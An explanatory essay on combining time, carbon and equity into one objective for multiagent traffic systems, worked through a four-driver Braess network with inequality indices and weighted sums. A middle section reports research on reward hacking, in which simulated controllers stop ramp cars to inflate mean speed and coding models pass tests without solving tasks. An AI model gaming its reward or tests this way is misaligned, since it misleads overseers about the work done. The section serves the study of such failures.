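# Designing objectives that combine several social values in multiagent systems

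## What it means to give many agents one objective

In a multiagent system, several agents each choose their own actions and affect one another's results. Road traffic is the usual example. The agents are drivers, or the navigation programs that pick routes for them, and every car on a busy road slows the rest. Planners of such systems tend to have several aims. A city may want short commutes, low greenhouse gas emissions and little inequity between its residents. To compare a quicker traffic pattern with a cleaner one, the city needs a single standard that covers all three aims. It then has to get drivers to act in line with that standard, even though they never agreed to it. Researchers in multiagent learning, welfare economics, social choice theory (the study of collective decisions) and transport have each worked on parts of this problem.

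Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, stated it in a general form. They start from agents that already have sensible aims, such as self-driving cars that each try to get an occupant to work quickly, and ask how to modify those aims so that the whole system serves "an arbitrary global objective". Their example is average commute time plus greenhouse gas emissions. (They managed this in some small games and proved that their method cannot do it in others.)

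An arbitrary objective can include things that no agent cares about. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), the earlier work that Kwon and colleagues extend, minimises the sum of the agents' own losses, which includes only what at least one agent already cares about. If every driver wants only to arrive early, that sum leaves out emissions.

A single agent's *local objective* is what it tries to achieve, here the shortest possible trip. The *global objective* is what the designer wants from the system as a whole, written as one function of the outcome. To write that function, the designer needs a *measure*, or number that represents each value, such as kilograms of carbon dioxide for climate harm. A global objective that combines measures of several values is a *composite objective*.

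### Conflicts between values and conflicts between agents

Even a single person can face a conflict between values, such as saving money and saving time. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) describe a commuter who can take a taxi, which costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, or a train, which costs 5 and takes 30 minutes.

Suppose a second commuter can share the taxi, so that each pays 10, and the first commuter would pay up to 0.5 for every minute saved. If the second commuter takes the taxi, joining them costs the first 5 more than the train and saves 20 minutes. That is 0.25 a minute, so the taxi is worth it. If the second commuter takes the train, the taxi costs the first 15 more for the same 20 minutes, or 0.75 a minute, which is more than they would pay. The first commuter's best choice now depends on what the second does. This dependence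 makes conflict between agents possible, because the choice that suits one commuter may make the other's trip slower or more expensive.

Conflict between agents and conflict between values can occur separately. If a single dispatcher controls every car in a city, the agents no longer conflict, because only one party is choosing, but the dispatcher still has to decide how much delay a kilogram of carbon is worth. If the drivers choose for themselves and time is the only value that counts, there is no conflict between values, but the drivers still get in one another's way. In Rădulescu and colleagues' formal version of the dispatcher's case, all agents receive the same rewards and value them in the same way, so one controller choosing everybody's actions faces the same problem as a single agent would, but with far more combinations to search.

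People easily confuse choosing an objective with getting agents to follow it, and this leads to the wrong remedy. A toll may align drivers' choices with an objective, but it cannot determine what the objective should be. Conversely, even if a council agreed unanimously on the exact worth of a kilogram of carbon, drivers would have the same reasons as before to take the quickest road. The council also can't simply give drivers its objective. Kwon and colleagues rule that out for traffic because people really do want to shorten their own commutes, whatever the city's average.

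### Four drivers and five roads

Gemp and colleagues used a small road network that Kwon and colleagues took over, and it is small enough to work by hand. Four drivers travel from a start S to an end E. Two outer routes run through the intermediate points A and B, and a shortcut joins A to B:

- Road S-A takes 10 minutes for each car on it, so three cars need 30 minutes each. Road B-E works in the same way.
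- Roads A-E and S-B take 45 minutes however many cars use them.
- The shortcut A-B takes no time.

A driver can therefore go S-A-E, S-B-E or, by the shortcut, S-A-B-E. Suppose that a trip by either outer route produces 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide and a trip by the shortcut produces 2. These figures are invented, but they follow the common simplification that shorter routes are cleaner. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (Griesbach, Harks and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses road length as a stand-in for emissions in its computations on real street maps. Real emissions can also vary with traffic flow, but these figures are fixed.

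Inequality also needs a measure. Kwon and colleagues add up the absolute differences, in minutes, between each of the four drivers' commutes and the mean commute. Other formulas can rank the same outcomes differently.

For a given number of drivers on the shortcut, the rest can split between the outer routes in several ways. The most even split always gives the least total time, and no other split has less inequality. These most even splits are as follows.

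| Drivers on the shortcut | Drivers on S-A-E and S-B-E | Commutes (minutes) | Total minutes | Total kg of CO2 | Inequality (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even split) | 2 and 2 | 65, 65, 65, 65 | 260 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 75, 75, 65, 50 | 265 | 14 | 35 |
| 2 (mixed assignment) | 1 and 1 | 75, 75, 60, 60 | 270 | 12 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 85, 70, 70, 70 | 295 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 4 (all on the shortcut) | 0 and 0 | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 320 | 8 | 0 |

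In the mixed assignment, road S-A carries three cars, two heading for the shortcut and one staying on S-A-E, so it takes 30 minutes. Road B-E also carries three cars and takes 30 minutes. Each driver on an outer route spends 30 + 45 = 75 minutes, and each driver on the shortcut spends 30 + 0 + 30 = 60. The total is 75 + 75 + 60 + 60 = 270 minutes, and the mean is 67.5. Each driver's time differs from the mean by 7.5 minutes, so the inequality is 4 × 7.5 = 30. Emissions are 2 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 12 kilograms.

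Four drivers choosing among three routes have 81 combinations. The five outcomes in the table cover 51 of them, because combinations that differ only in which driver takes which route, or in swapping the two outer routes, count as the same outcome. Each of the other 30 is slower than the listed outcome with the same number of drivers on the shortcut, and no better on carbon or inequality.

### Why every driver takes the shortcut

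If the drivers could reach E only by the outer routes, they would settle into the even split, with each trip taking 65 minutes. No driver would want to switch routes, because they would be the third car on the other 10-minutes-per-car road and their trip would take 75 minutes.

Once the shortcut opens, drivers have a reason to abandon the even split. A driver on S-B-E can switch from the 45-minute road S-B to S-A, which takes 30 minutes even with a third car on it. This shortens that driver's commute from 65 to 50 minutes but lengthens the commutes of the two drivers on S-A-E from 65 to 75. The driver who switches gains 15 minutes, and the others lose 20 in total. A driver on S-A-E then switches to the shortcut too, again gaining 15 minutes while the others lose 20. The third and fourth drivers to switch gain only 5 minutes each, and each time the others lose 30. All four drivers end up on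 the shortcut with 80-minute commutes, 15 minutes longer than before it opened.

They cannot get back by acting alone. A driver who returned to an outer route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Such a state, in which no agent can do better by its own objective by changing only its own action, is a (Nash) *equilibrium*. In symbols, if $c_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ is the cost to agent $i$ when it chooses $a_i$ and the others choose $a_{-i}$, the combination $a^*$ is an equilibrium when

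$$c_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \le c_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative $a_i$. In the four-driver network there is only one. The shortcut replaces a road that always takes 45 minutes with one that takes at most 40, so it is the quicker choice whatever the other three drivers do.

An equilibrium describes where behaviour settles, but real agents may not reach it. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, stress that commuters who learn by trial and error do not necessarily converge to one. The equilibrium prediction is safer in this network than in most, because drivers can discover that the shortcut is quicker without predicting what others will do.

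This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published it in 1968, in a paper that Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. In his example, six cars each take 83 minutes before the new road is built and 92 minutes after (*Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, 2020). In a web note, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess calls the effect counterintuitive rather than paradoxical and attributes it to the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum.

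The effect also depends on how heavy the traffic is. With two drivers on the same roads, the shortcut cuts each commute from 55 minutes to 40. With eight, nobody uses it at equilibrium, because roads S-A and B-E are already so full that the detour no longer saves time. The shortcut does harm only at traffic levels between these two. Michailidis and colleagues cite observations of the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul. Kwon and colleagues add the Strand in central London, where the council expected closing the street to motorists to improve both traffic flow and the public space. This is weaker evidence because it is a forecast by the scheme's promoter.

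The usual yardstick for the damage is the *price of anarchy*, the cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest attainable cost. For total time in the four-driver network,

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{320}{260} \approx 1.23.$$

So self-interest makes these drivers spend 23 per cent more time than they need to. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, shows that the ratio of self-interested to optimal total travel time is at most 4/3 in networks where the time on each road rises linearly with its traffic, and that the ratio has no upper limit where travel times grow without limit as a road nears capacity. The 4/3 limit assumes that traffic is a continuous flow, so it does not strictly apply to four indivisible cars, although their ratio of 1.23 is below it.

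Garrido-Merchán (2026) concludes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that when programs are trained to choose routes, a shortfall equal to the price of anarchy means the system is working as specified, and only a larger one points to a failure of learning. Four routing programs that end up with 80-minute commutes have fully learned their local objectives, so a better learning algorithm would not shorten the commutes.

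The price of anarchy depends on what is being measured. If we measure carbon instead of time, the equilibrium produces 8 kilograms, the lowest attainable amount, so the price of anarchy is 1 even though the drivers did not consider emissions. A value of 1 for time also doesn't guarantee a good result on other measures. Michailidis and colleagues found exactly 1.0 for a simplified Amsterdam metro before its north-south line opened, yet the average cost of a trip to the centre differed by 27 units between commuters from the two sides of the city.

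### Why the numbers do not pick a winner

Suppose the dispatcher from the thought experiment now takes over all four cars. The drivers' incentives no longer matter, and the dispatcher can choose any outcome in the table. Which one is best?

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no other outcome is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. All such outcomes together form the *Pareto frontier*. Pareto optimality is useful for ruling out bad options, such as the 30 wasteful combinations above, but it rules out none of the remaining five. Going down the table, total time rises at every step, from 260 to 320 minutes, and emissions fall at every step, from 16 kilograms to 8, so of any two outcomes, one is quicker and the other is cleaner. This is still true when inequality is added as a third measure, so all five outcomes stay on the frontier.

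The even split takes the least time, putting everyone on the shortcut emits the least carbon, and both treat drivers equally. A city that cared only about equality and one of the other two values would therefore have a clear best choice. Inequality arises in the compromises between time and carbon. In the mixed assignment, two people drive for 60 minutes and two for 75, and the three totals don't determine who should get the shorter trip. A dispatcher who chooses this assignment to settle a conflict between values therefore still faces a conflict between agents.

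Economists often apply Pareto's test to people instead of measures, which can change the result. The outcome where all four drivers take the shortcut fails when the test is applied to their commutes, because every driver would be better off in the even split, but it passes on the city's three measures because its emissions, 8 kilograms, are the lowest of any outcome.

The test also depends on how the designer measures each value. Kwon and colleagues invented a different emissions rule for the same network, in which trees absorb the carbon from one car on each outer route and two cars on the shortcut. Under that rule, the mixed assignment emits nothing, while the even split and putting every car on the shortcut each emit two cars' worth of carbon. Putting every car on the shortcut is then no longer on the frontier, because the even split matches it on carbon and inequality and saves an hour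 of driving.

With the 4 and 2 kilograms assumed here, all five outcomes stay on the frontier, and the table shows only the trade-offs between them. Each of the first two drivers to move onto the shortcut saves 2 kilograms of carbon but adds 5 minutes of travel time in total, while each of the last two saves the same amount but adds 25 minutes. Whether a kilogram of carbon is worth 2.5 or 12.5 minutes of other people's time is a question about values that further measurement of the roads would not answer.

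## Choosing what to measure for each value

Someone had to choose a measure each for time, climate and equity before the four-driver table could show any trade-offs. Each value has other reasonable measures, and several of them would rank the five outcomes differently, even before any weights were set.

### Time

For a fixed number of drivers, the average commute ranks outcomes in the same order as total time. It leaves out how much a commute varies from day to day. Suppose a road takes 60 minutes on nine days out of ten and 110 on the tenth. The average is 65 minutes, the same as in the even split, but a nurse who can't be late for a shift has to allow 110 minutes every day. Planners who care about this variation use a measure of reliability, often the time a traveller must allow to arrive on time on 95 per cent of days. A road that always takes 80 minutes is better by that measure than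 the variable road, which requires 110.

The average commute also leaves out people who don't travel, such as someone who turned down a job because it was too far away. An access measure avoids this by counting the jobs, schools or clinics that residents could reach within a set time, whether or not they go. The designer then has to choose the time limit. If all four drivers' jobs are at E and the limit is 60 minutes, the mixed assignment is the best outcome, with two drivers within reach of work, and the even split is among the worst, with none. With a 65-minute limit, the even split puts all four within reach, while the mixed assignment still puts only two.

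Average speed can hide harm to a few drivers, even though road sensors record it directly and it usually rises when commutes get shorter. Suppose ten cars are moving at 50 kilometres an hour, and one of them is merging from a ramp. If that car stops on the ramp and the other nine speed up to 60, the average rises to 54, even though the stopped driver never gets to work.

### Rewarding a controller for speed

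Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, saw a program do this in a traffic simulator. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The resulting behaviour is its *policy*. Most of the simulated cars followed a standard model of human driving, while the policy set the acceleration of a few self-driving cars, including those trying to join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes and little acceleration, which stood for low carbon emissions, but the reward used mean speed as a stand-in, or *proxy*, for commute time.

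The experiment compared policies of different sizes, all trained on the proxy, mean speed, and scored on the true objective, average commute time. Smaller policies merged the ramp cars onto the highway, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp. This raised mean speed because highway cars greatly outnumbered ramp cars, but it lengthened the average commute because the people on the ramp were stuck. The change came suddenly at a certain size, so tests on smaller policies would have given little warning.

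The proxy in the merge example was one of nine faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues tested across traffic, Covid restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Optimising the proxy lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was sudden. Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some used a different quantity for the same idea, such as speed for commute time, and one measured speed only near the merge. A city makes that last mistake if it monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

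Mean speed was still a reasonable choice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that higher speeds in the same merge correlate with shorter commutes when the self-driving cars behave like human drivers. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation there, but they measured it on policies that were being trained on the proxy. How well a proxy tracks a value depends on the agents' behaviour, which optimisation changes.

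Laidlaw and colleagues built their definition of *reward hacking* on this. Let $J(\pi, R)$ be the average reward $R$ that a policy $\pi$ earns, with later rewards discounted. A proxy $\tilde{R}$ has to correlate with the true reward $R$ under some ordinary base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\tilde{R}$ does worse on the true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

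In the merge, human-like driving scored −2,280 on the true reward. Optimising speed lowered this to −57,380, about 25 times as bad. A policy trained on the true reward scored −930.

Their remedy is to penalise a policy for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a policy that does so incurs a large penalty. With the best penalty setting, the score was −1.15 thousand, better than human-like driving even though the program was still learning from speed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that this score is somewhat optimistic, because finding the best setting required the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't observe. Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train the policy against the worst reward function that still correlates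 with the proxy to an assumed degree. In the traffic task and others, this gave better worst-case results than the earlier method and stayed competitive on the true reward.

Pan and colleagues expected the problem to grow as agents became more capable. Later evidence is mixed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports the general pattern, finding that optimising a proxy first raised the true objective and then lowered it in a wide range of simulated environments. Recent work on language models mostly concerns programming, where a model can hack its reward by passing the tests without solving the problem. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a hack rate of 0.08 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.45 to 0.50 for models with 7 to 8 billion. But *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents, with stronger models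 showing smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never reached zero.

These results may be compatible, because a very weak model can't find the exploit and a strong one can often do the task without it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models hacked more as their games got harder, as this account predicts. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found less hacking in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models but could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks. Training matters as well as size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, cites exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for one DeepSeek model and 13.9 per cent for a related model with extra reinforcement learning, and declines to infer any general effect of scale. A city shouldn't count on a more capable controller to make up for a badly chosen measure.

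### Climate

The carbon column of the four-driver table counts only tailpipe emissions. If all four drivers bought electric cars, every row would show zero, even though generating the electricity and building the cars also cause emissions. A life-cycle measure includes these emissions, which have to be counted whenever the policy can change them. Building a car emits the same amount whichever route its owner takes to work, so counting it would add a constant to every row without changing the ranking. But for a policy that changes which cars people buy, leaving it out could reverse the ranking.

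Most emission figures in this field come from models. Some models use only the distance driven, while more detailed ones calculate emissions from how each car moves. Roadside monitors measure the air directly, but their readings also depend on the weather and other sources of pollution, a problem that also affects New York's disputed air-quality figures, discussed later.

Once the city has a carbon measure, it could reward a traffic-light controller for lowering it. Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) tried this in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, using a program that chose every five seconds which direction got the green light at one simulated crossroads. They trained the program on several rewards in turn, based on modelled emissions, average speed, queue length, braking and two combinations of these, and tracked carbon dioxide throughout.

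Using emissions directly as the reward measure worked badly. The program improved in the first simulated hour, then stalled at higher emissions than the program rewarded for speed. The lowest emissions came from a reward that combined queue length and braking. When each was used alone, rewarding short queues reduced emissions only modestly, and rewarding gentle braking didn't reduce them at all, perhaps because cars standing at a red light don't brake. Weighting the two equally worked best in both steady and varying traffic. Combining measures doesn't always help, though, since adding queue length to speed made the results worse unless queue length had a weight close to zero.

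The emissions reward tracked emissions perfectly, with a rank correlation of −1, because it was the same quantity with the sign reversed. The rank correlation was −0.89 for queue length and braking together, −0.83 for speed and +0.51 for braking alone, so a better braking score went with more carbon. But Schumacher and colleagues point out that emissions depend on many things a traffic light doesn't control, which makes it hard for a program trained on the emissions reward to learn which of its choices helped. Their evidence comes from one junction, one fairly simple learning algorithm and modelled emissions, and a stronger algorithm might learn from it anyway. Still, the city should judge the result in kilograms of carbon, but it may have to train the controller on a different measure.

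### Inequity

An inequality measure needs an answer to three questions before anyone picks a formula: inequality of what, among whom, and over what period?

Suppose all four drivers take 65 minutes and pay a road charge of 5 a day. Their commute times are equal, but the charge is 5 per cent of the pay of someone who earns 100 a day and 1 per cent of the pay of someone who earns 500. Measured inequality also depends on which groups are compared. If both slow drivers in the mixed assignment live in the same district, the gap between the district averages is 15 minutes. If each district has one slow driver and one fast one, the gap is zero, although the individual drivers are no better off. Averaging over a longer period can also hide inequality. Drivers who take turns on the slow and fast routes each average 67.5 minutes, although their commutes are unequal every day.

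Take the simplest answers, which are minutes, among the four drivers, on one day. Write $x_i$ for driver $i$'s commute, $\bar{x}$ for the mean and $n$ for the number of drivers. The *mean absolute deviation* is the average distance from the mean, or a quarter of the earlier table's inequality figure:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i - \bar{x}|$$

The *Gini index* compares every driver with every other and divides by the mean, so it has no units:

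$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{x}}\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|$$

Economists designed the Gini index for incomes, where more is better. For commutes, where less is better, the index can improve when everyone is worse off. Adding 20 minutes to everyone's trip in the mixed assignment lowers it from 0.056 to 0.043, because the same gaps are a smaller share of a longer commute. The mean absolute deviation stays the same.

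The *Atkinson index*, which the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970, also needs a quantity of which more is better. One option is the time each driver has left out of a daily travel budget of 120 minutes, written $y_i$. The index is then

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{\bar{y}}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets how much extra weight the index gives to people with little. The term in the large brackets, with its exponent, is the *equally distributed equivalent*, the amount that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the drivers in the mixed assignment have 45, 45, 60 and 60 minutes left, a mean of 52.5, and the equivalent is 51.4. The index is 1 − 51.4/52.5, or about 0.02, which means that an equal distribution would be as good with about 2 per cent less spare time in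 total.

The position of the worst-off is simpler, since it is just the longest commute.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Mean absolute deviation (minutes) | Gini index of commutes | Atkinson index of time left | Longest commute (minutes) | Equally distributed equivalent (minutes left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even split) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 55.0 |
| 1 | 8.75 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 75 | 52.0 |
| 2 (mixed assignment) | 7.5 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 75 | 51.4 |
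| 3 | 5.6 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 85 | 45.2 |
| 4 (all on the shortcut) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 40.0 |

How the row with three drivers on the shortcut ranks depends on the formula. Its commutes are 85, 70, 70 and 70 minutes. By the mean absolute deviation and the Gini index, it is more equal than the mixed assignment. By the Atkinson index it is less equal, because one driver has only 35 minutes of the travel budget left and the index gives extra weight to the lowest amounts. By the longest commute, it is the worst outcome of all. The Atkinson result also depends on the travel budget, which I set at 120 minutes for illustration. With a budget of 180 minutes, this row is more equal than the mixed assignment by the Atkinson index too (0.0040 against 0.0044).

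### Levelling down

Many philosophers are troubled that three of these measures give the same perfect score whether everyone takes 80 minutes or everyone takes 65. The score can even improve when some people are made worse off and nobody benefits. If the two faster drivers in the mixed assignment were held at the side of the road for 15 minutes, all four drivers would take 75 minutes and measured inequality would fall to zero.

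Derek Parfit named the *levelling-down objection* in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* If inequality is bad in itself, then delaying the faster drivers makes the outcome better in at least one respect. Critics object that it is better for no one, since the slower drivers still take 75 minutes and the faster ones lose 15 minutes. They conclude that equality has no value of its own.

Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. They grant that holding up the faster drivers improves equality, but think the half hour it wastes in total outweighs that gain. A composite objective can make the same trade-off, because total time distinguishes 65 minutes for all from 80 for all, while equality alone doesn't. This answers the practical worry if the weight on equality isn't too high, but it doesn't answer a critic who denies that there was any gain to outweigh. Larry Temkin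 responds to that critic by rejecting the assumption that an outcome can be better in some respect only if it is better for someone. He argues that many people think it bad when the wicked prosper and the good suffer, even where no one would gain from a change. The central question is whether unequal commutes are bad in that impersonal way, and people's intuitions about it differ.

*Prioritarians* keep the concern for the badly off and drop the comparison between people. On their view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. The designer adds up $g(y_i)$ over all drivers, where $g$ rises with time left but ever more slowly. Choosing $g(y) = -1/y$ ranks the outcomes exactly as the last column of the table does. The even split comes first, at 55 minutes, and putting everyone on the shortcut comes last, at 40. Holding up the faster drivers lowers the mixed assignment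 from 51.4 to 45, so levelling down never counts as an improvement. (The longest commute doesn't reward it either, but it doesn't register the waste.)

Prioritarianism has its own drawbacks. It needs an absolute scale of how well off people are, and someone must decide how fast $g$ flattens. It also gives no weight to the gap itself when one driver takes 75 minutes and a neighbour takes 60. Because the prioritarian score already counts everyone's time, a designer who adds it to total minutes counts time twice.

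### What an objective leaves out

A city can measure time, carbon and inequity carefully and still leave out noise, safety and much else that its residents care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about objectives that omit part of what people value.

In their model, $L$ attributes describe the world, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ determines which states $s$ are possible, and increasing any attribute uses more of these resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value. An agent receives an objective that covers only some of the attributes and keeps increasing that objective towards its maximum.

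If the optimization process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the objective. This would increase the objective, so the agent could not yet have reached the maximum.

That need not be a disaster, since the gains might be worth it. The theorem identifies when they aren't. Its main condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If so, and if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually takes utility below any level one cares to name. The condition is also necessary: without it, some incomplete objective and some way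 of pursuing it escape this result. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for it to hold. The more of an attribute people have, the less utility another unit of resources spent on it brings, while the losses elsewhere keep mounting. (The formal version also assumes that utilities and costs add up across attributes and that no attribute ever becomes almost free.)

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four amounts can total at most 100. Utility is highest at 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If that system starts with high diversity and well-being, utility rises at first and falls only later, so early results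 can look encouraging.

How far this applies to a city depends on how low each attribute can fall and how hard the system optimises. In the four-driver network, a controller that minimises carbon and ignores time puts everyone on the shortcut, where each trip takes 80 minutes, so the damage is limited. The theorem's unlimited losses require an omitted attribute that can fall very far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the agent hold constant every attribute omitted from its objective, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. They admit that this is hard because it means protecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The other is to revise the objective regularly to include the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement for a while if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world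 slowly compared with the pace of revision. Without the assumption that the agent wastes nothing, the safest course in their model is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies works better. If the agent trades only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable, holds the rest fixed and receives a new objective after each step, the process converges on the best possible state. All of this requires that the agent can't stop people from changing its objective.

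### Means treated as ends

A list can also include too much. People often value things, such as free-flowing traffic, mainly as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding the means even slightly can lead to very poor results.

The example has three states. An agent is usually in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and takes the agent to an intermediate state with reward −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and its average reward is $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.97 per step.

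Now suppose the designer rewards the intermediate state with 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward, because it is a step towards the goal. An agent that stays there collects 5 at every step. An agent that keeps moving on earns only about 1.03 per step on average, because each visit to the goal involves a long wait in the common state. So the agent stays, and by the true reward it earns −1 at every step, the worst average possible. The theorem shows that, within the three-state example, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ produce the same failure however small the share of the reward that goes to means.

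The example is fragile because the agent can't return to the valuable state often and can linger in a state that is promising but unrewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever both conditions hold, but have proved it only for their example. They point to an agent that earlier researchers trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key instead of finishing the level. They also show that learning a reward from people's choices can cause the mistake, because people choose things partly for what they expect to follow.

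Means are still useful in training because they give a program frequent feedback. In the crossroads experiment, rewarding short queues and gentle braking, both means to lower emissions, worked better than rewarding lower emissions directly. Schumacher and colleagues could tell which rewards had worked because they tracked carbon separately. If they had judged the program by its braking score, they would have preferred a controller that raised emissions.

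### Testing a list of measures

To check whether a list of measures is complete, a designer can ask what could get much worse without changing any of them. If the shortcut in the four-driver network ran past a school, for example, the danger to children would depend on how many cars used it, but the scores of all five outcomes would stay the same. Harm can also occur outside the area being measured, such as on local streets when the sensors are on the highway, or at power stations when only tailpipe emissions are counted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests looking first at unlisted things that compete with the listed measures for road space, money or time, because an optimiser will sacrifice them.

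Double counting is harder to notice because every item on the list may look reasonable. Suppose the city values a kilogram of carbon at 2 minutes of driving. Adding carbon to total time at that rate gives 292 for the even split and 294 for the mixed assignment, so the even split wins with the lower total. Then someone adds fuel use, also at a rate equivalent to 2 minutes per kilogram of carbon. Fuel and carbon rise and fall together, so each kilogram of carbon now counts for 4 minutes, and the mixed assignment wins with 318 against 324. Counting both may be a mistake, but a city could have a reason to do it, since fuel costs drivers money and carbon harms other people. A useful check is whether the second measure would still matter if the first value were fully taken care of.

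The last test is to look for the easiest way an agent could improve a measure without serving the value it stands for. Stopping cars on a ramp raises average speed, and delaying the faster drivers equalises commutes. A strong correlation between measure and value in past data isn't enough, because nobody was trying to raise the measure then. It is safer to train a controller on the measure in simulation and examine its behaviour. Automatic checks can't yet replace this inspection. Pan and colleagues tried three detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. When speed replaced commute time as the measure, the detectors rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

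## Choosing the rule that combines the measures

Suppose the city has chosen total minutes and kilograms of carbon dioxide as its measures. It still needs a *combining rule*, a function that turns several measures into one score or ranking. (Researchers call this *scalarisation* when the result is one number.) The choice of rule matters because each of the five outcomes in the four-driver table ranks first under at least one rule, with settings that a council could plausibly defend.

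### Weighted sums

Most designers add. If $T$ is total minutes, $C$ is kilograms of carbon dioxide and $w$ is the *weight* on carbon, in minutes per kilogram, the city chooses the outcome with the lowest

$$S = T + wC$$

The top-ranked assignment changes at the two rates the table gave for trading time against carbon. The even split ranks first below 2.5 minutes per kilogram, the mixed assignment between 2.5 and 12.5, and putting everyone on the shortcut above 12.5.

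The outcomes with one or three drivers on the shortcut never have the lowest score alone. With one driver there, the total is 265 minutes and 14 kilograms, exactly halfway between the even split and the mixed assignment on both measures. Its score is therefore always the average of theirs and can't be lower than both. It can only tie with them, at 2.5 minutes per kilogram, where all three score 300. Three drivers on the shortcut is halfway between the mixed assignment and everyone on the shortcut, and ties with them at 12.5 minutes per kilogram.

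Under a weighted sum, some Pareto-optimal outcomes can't even tie for the best score. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi that has time for three rides in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each. If rides in A have a weight of $a$ and rides in B have a weight of $1-a$, the three options score $3a$, $2(1-a)$ and 1. The balanced option beats the first only if $a$ is below 1/3 and the second only if $a$ is above 1/2, so no weight selects it. A designer who explores the Pareto frontier by trying one weight after another will miss such options, however small the steps between weights.

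Weighted sums remain popular for good reasons. With positive weights, the winning option is always Pareto-optimal. Anyone can see from the weights what the city will pay for a kilogram, and can dispute that figure. Standard learning algorithms can use a sum directly because the score for a whole day is the sum of the scores for its parts.

### Limits and priorities

A city can instead minimise one measure and put limits on the others:

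$$\text{minimise } T \quad \text{subject to} \quad C \le L$$

A limit of 14 kilograms selects the outcome with one driver on the shortcut, which the weighted sum could select only in a tie. A limit of 11 kilograms selects the outcome with three. Every outcome on the frontier is optimal for some limit.

The weakness of this rule is that it puts no bound on how much other measures can worsen in order to meet a limit. Tightening the limit from 12 kilograms to 11 adds 25 minutes of driving, and the tighter limit would still have to be met if it added 25 hours. An outcome also ranks no higher for doing better than the limit. Combining several limits can rule out all but a poor outcome. Suppose a city with a 14-kilogram limit also limits inequality to 20 minutes. The only outcome that meets both limits has everyone on the shortcut, and total time rises from 265 minutes to 320. With a limit of 7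 kilograms, no outcome qualifies. Limits work best for values with a real threshold, such as a legal maximum for air pollution.

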